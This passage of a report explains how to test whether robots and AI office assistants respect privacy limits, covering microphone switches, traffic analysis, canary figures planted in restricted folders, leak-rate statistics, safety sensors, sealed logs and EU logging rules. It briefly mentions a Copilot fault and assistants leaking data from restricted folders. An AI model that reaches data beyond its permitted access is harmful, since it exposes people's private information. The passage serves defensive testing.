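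| Trying every route | Which known routes lack a check | Routes the tester hasn't thought of |
| Breaking the control on purpose | Whether the system fails closed after that fault | What happens after other faults |

To test a microphone switch, an engineer plays a steady tone, places a probe on the microphone's output line and flips the switch. If the tone disappears from the line, the switch cuts the power or the signal. If the tone remains and only an input to the processor changes, the switch relies on software to stop listening. The engineer also has to look for a second microphone and for loudspeakers wired so they could pick up sound. The result applies only to the device tested, since a manufacturer may change the circuit in a later batch.

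A tester can check whether a device transmits sound, without opening it, by recording its network traffic. The tester connects the device through a computer that logs every connection, then alternates periods of speech and silence. If the device sends much more data during speech, it is probably transmitting sound. The recording should run for days and include a restart, to catch delayed uploads. It should also cover Bluetooth and any mobile connection, which bypass the home router.

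Testers can measure the volume of encrypted traffic without being able to read it, but a small volume doesn't prove that a device isn't sending out what it hears. Unitree's G1 robot sent reports of about 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes. That is far too little for five minutes of intelligible sound, but enough for a transcript, since five minutes of speech at 150 words a minute and 6 bytes a word takes up 4.5 kilobytes. The reports actually held battery and joint readings, which their volume alone could not have shown.

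For *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yucheng Yang and colleagues tested the mute buttons in video-conferencing apps by tracing sound data through the software as it ran. Some apps kept reading the microphone while muted, and one sent statistics about the sound to its maker's servers. From these statistics, the researchers could distinguish six background activities, such as cooking and typing, with about 82% accuracy. A test that checked only for uploaded speech would have missed this.

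To test an office assistant, a tester can plant a file in each restricted folder with an invented fact, such as a budget of £48,317 for a project that doesn't exist. Each folder gets a different figure, so a leaked figure identifies the folder it came from. The tester then asks the assistant about the project and searches its answers, stored prompts and outgoing messages for the figures. Someone also has to read the answers, since a model might write "just under £50,000" instead of the exact figure. In a similar test for a home robot, the tester leaves a card with a code word in an off-limits room and later asks the company for all the footage it holds of the home.

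The same information is often available by several routes. An assistant might find a salary through search, a shared link, an e-mail attachment, an old summary or a picture of the screen. Combining 5 routes with 4 kinds of request and 3 types of user account gives 60 cases to test, most of which software can run automatically. Copilot's fault of early 2026 affected only two mail folders, so a test in the inbox would probably have missed it.

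Testers can break a control on purpose to see what happens when it fails. They can stop the blurring program during a remote session, fill the robot's storage, cut its network connection or restart it inside a room where its camera should be off. In each case they check whether unfiltered video gets out.

All of these tests need repeating after an update, and the record should name the software version. Updates to security software need the same tests, as it can be compromised too. *SoK* mentions a tampered copy of SROS2, a package meant to secure robot software. An organisation with several robots can update one first and test it for a day before updating the rest.

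### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester speaks to a muted assistant 300 times and finds no leak. If each trial has the same probability *p* of a leak and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

With no leaks in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1% per trial. The shortcut for zero leaks is to divide 3 by the number of trials. One leak in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

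Even after 300 tests with no leaks, a bound of 1% leaves room for a substantial risk. If the true rate were 1%, a household that held 100 private conversations near the device would have a 63% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no leaks. These bounds assume that the test detects every leak. If it detects only half of them, 300 tests with no detected leaks give a bound of about 2%.

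The weakest assumption is often that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester runs 30 trials in each of ten settings, such as different rooms or software versions, and a device either always leaks in a given setting or never does. Repeating a trial in the same setting then adds no information, so the 300 trials count as only ten observations. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% of settings, even if the tester chose the ten at random.

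The calculation applies only to the conditions that were tested. A microphone mute might work 3,000 times in English and fail after a power cut. Ordinary trials will also almost never include a rare command that turns the microphone back on, but an attacker who knows the command will use it every time. Repeated trials are best suited to faults that occur by chance, such as a detector missing a face. For attacks, it is more useful to inspect the mechanism and pay someone to try to defeat it.

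### When a robot needs its sensors for safety

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. The door can be both secure and safe because it stops people outside from entering but lets those inside leave in an emergency. A robot's camera can't separate the two requirements this way, because the picture that shows a toddler in the robot's path may also show a letter on the table. *SoK* treats physical harm as a consequence of security and privacy failures, which leaves out the harm that a privacy measure can cause.

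One partial answer is a separate safety sensor that reports only whether something is nearby. Many industrial mobile robots have a laser scanner that stops the wheels when a person comes too close, without using the main camera. The scanner doesn't need to produce a picture or send its data anywhere. It can still reveal some information, as the experiments on eavesdropping through a vacuum's lidar showed. A scanner that looks along the floor can also miss a table top or an outstretched arm.

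How far the safety sensor has to reach depends on speed. A robot that travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 80 centimetres. At 0.3 metres per second it needs about 14. A slow robot may therefore be able to manage with short-range sensors when its camera is off, although it would take much longer to clean a floor.

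If the robot has no adequate substitute for the sensor, turning the sensor off should stop the robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes this approach to protective devices in the machines it covers. If any component of such a device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be prevented from starting. Similarly, a lost network connection must not create a dangerous situation, so an operator should be able to block a covered robot's internet access for privacy without making it unsafe.

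The regulation also allows for machines that sometimes have to run with a protective device disabled. In that mode, the machine may make dangerous movements only while someone holds down a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk. A factory could use this mode to slowly move a robot out of a meeting room with its camera off, while an employee walks beside it holding down the control.

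Stopping is risky for some robots. A wheeled vacuum can stop safely, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses the sensors it balances with, and a robot carrying hot soup needs somewhere to set the soup down. A privacy switch on such a robot could signal it to sit or set down its load, then cut the camera's power after ten seconds. A simple timer circuit should control the delay so that a software fault can't extend it.

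A robot with its microphone muted can't hear someone who falls in the kitchen and calls for help. Tau's remote operators can't hear a customer shout "stop" either, so the customer needs a gesture the operator will recognise or a stop button within reach.

A robot could listen only for calls for help and process the sound on the device. But that requires a live microphone, and a television drama will sometimes set off the detector. A wearable alarm button needs no microphone, but people forget to wear it or may be unable to press it. The right choice depends on who lives in the home. An older person who lives alone may reasonably accept a microphone that a household of four healthy adults would leave off. Whoever mutes the robot should at least see a warning that it can no longer respond to calls for help.

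### Keeping evidence of accidents

In her piece for IAPP, Erin Relford recommends limiting how long companies keep data when a robot accidentally captures someone's identity. But a person who breaks a wrist in a fall may need that data to show that the robot caused the fall.

A short buffer, like the one in a voice assistant, can partly satisfy both needs. The robot saves the last 30 seconds only if it detects a collision or someone presses the stop button. If it also saves the next 10 seconds, three such events in an hour-long visit leave 2 minutes of data instead of 60. Event data recorders in cars work on this principle, and typically save a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings from before a crash.

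The buffer helps only if the robot detects that something has gone wrong. The taps that Tau's robot left dripping during one visit would not have triggered a collision sensor, and the robot would have overwritten the evidence by the time someone found the water. A longer log of movements and commands, without pictures, could provide some of the missing evidence, such as a record that the robot turned a tap at 10:42 and never turned it back.

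A sealed log holds more but is harder to read. The robot encrypts each entry, and opening the log takes two keys. The household might keep one and an independent investigator the other. This follows another principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, separation of privilege, which banks apply to safe-deposit boxes. The manufacturer then can't browse the log for training data, and the household alone can't read what a visitor said.

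To reveal changes, the robot can also link the entries. If *e*ₙ is a new entry and *H* is a function that computes a short fingerprint, each fingerprint includes the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the robot could recalculate them all, so the robot should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an independent party, who learns nothing about the contents. A sealed entry can still be wrong, for example if the robot misjudged its position and logged the wrong room. Sealing also doesn't replace deletion, because a court might order both key holders to open the log.

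### What EU law requires

EU law requires some AI systems and machines to keep records. *Article 12* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and allow its provider and the organisation using it to monitor it. The general duty is to record relevant events, not necessarily raw video or sound.

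The act sets more specific logging rules for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An organisation may therefore have to keep a picture of a matched face, but Article 12 does not require it to keep pictures of passers-by who were not matched.

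Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both duties apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Data minimisation therefore has some legal basis as a reason to keep logs for less time, but organisations have to work out when a shorter period is justified.

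In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's logging rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which already has its own record-keeping duties that start earlier.

| Rule | What the record covers | How long | Applies from |
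|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in certain regulated products | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, all covered machines | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
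| Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines that learn | Safety-related decisions by software | One year | 20 January 2027 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | To be set by the Commission | To be set | By 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's logging duties probably won't apply to most household robots and general office assistants, because they are not high-risk. According to a recital of the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience or to assist users does not perform a safety function. AI that helps a robot avoid people could perform one. Models on sale before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

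The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, which probably includes robot vacuums. A humanoid that cleans, carries and opens doors is harder to classify. The regulation much more clearly applies to a robot that inspects a factory.

For covered machines, the regulation supports some of the tests described above. A machine must show which safety-relevant software it has installed and collect evidence when anyone changes its software or configuration, which could reveal that someone had loosened a limit. But the five-year and one-year records exist only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The regulation doesn't give the factory, or an employee whom the robot filmed, a right to read them. Restricting access protects privacy and trade secrets, but the people best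 placed to notice a problem may not see the evidence.

In January 2026, manufacturers asked for a delay to the duties on software evidence and the five-year log. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear and that the technical standards would not arrive until late 2026. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposed a delay. The Omnibus left the January 2027 date unchanged. The manufacturers' complaint about late standards is reasonable, since a company can't easily design a log before it knows what an inspector will accept. But a delay would have left workers beside machines without such a log for longer.

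### Who checks the limits, and who sees the results

Public, independent audits of sensor limits are rare. There appears to be none for Tau's microphones or for the no-go zones on 1X's NEO. Much of the best evidence about devices comes from researchers who tested them uninvited, as with the MacBook camera light and Unitree's G1. These researchers can publish what they find, but they usually test one model once and have no duty to retest it after an update.

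The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning before a machine goes on sale. According to ETUC, industry associations asked to postpone this requirement until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance. The assessment concerns physical safety, so an assessor might establish that a robot stops for a person without checking whether its muted microphone is really off. Authorities and assessors must also keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest, so a buyer may see a declaration that the machine complies but not the detailed results.

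The European standard ETSI EN 303 645, which laboratories use to test connected household products, requires manufacturers to document all of a device's external sensors clearly, but not to include a switch that disconnects them. A security certificate based on this standard can therefore help a buyer learn that a vacuum has a microphone, but it doesn't prove that the microphone's mute function works.

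Many companies commission a SOC 2 report on their cloud services, in which an auditor examines their controls over security and sometimes privacy. They usually share it only with business customers who agree to keep it confidential. An organisation that leases fifty robots can ask for the report and negotiate the right to run its own tests, but a household generally has to rely on the company's summary.

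Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should not depend on keeping its design secret, and that sceptical users should be able to check for themselves that it works. A manufacturer could follow this advice by publishing the circuit diagram of its microphone switch and an auditor's full test results. The results would need to list the hardware and software versions, the routes and faults the auditor tried, and the number of trials. Customers could then see whether the audit covered the version running on their robot.
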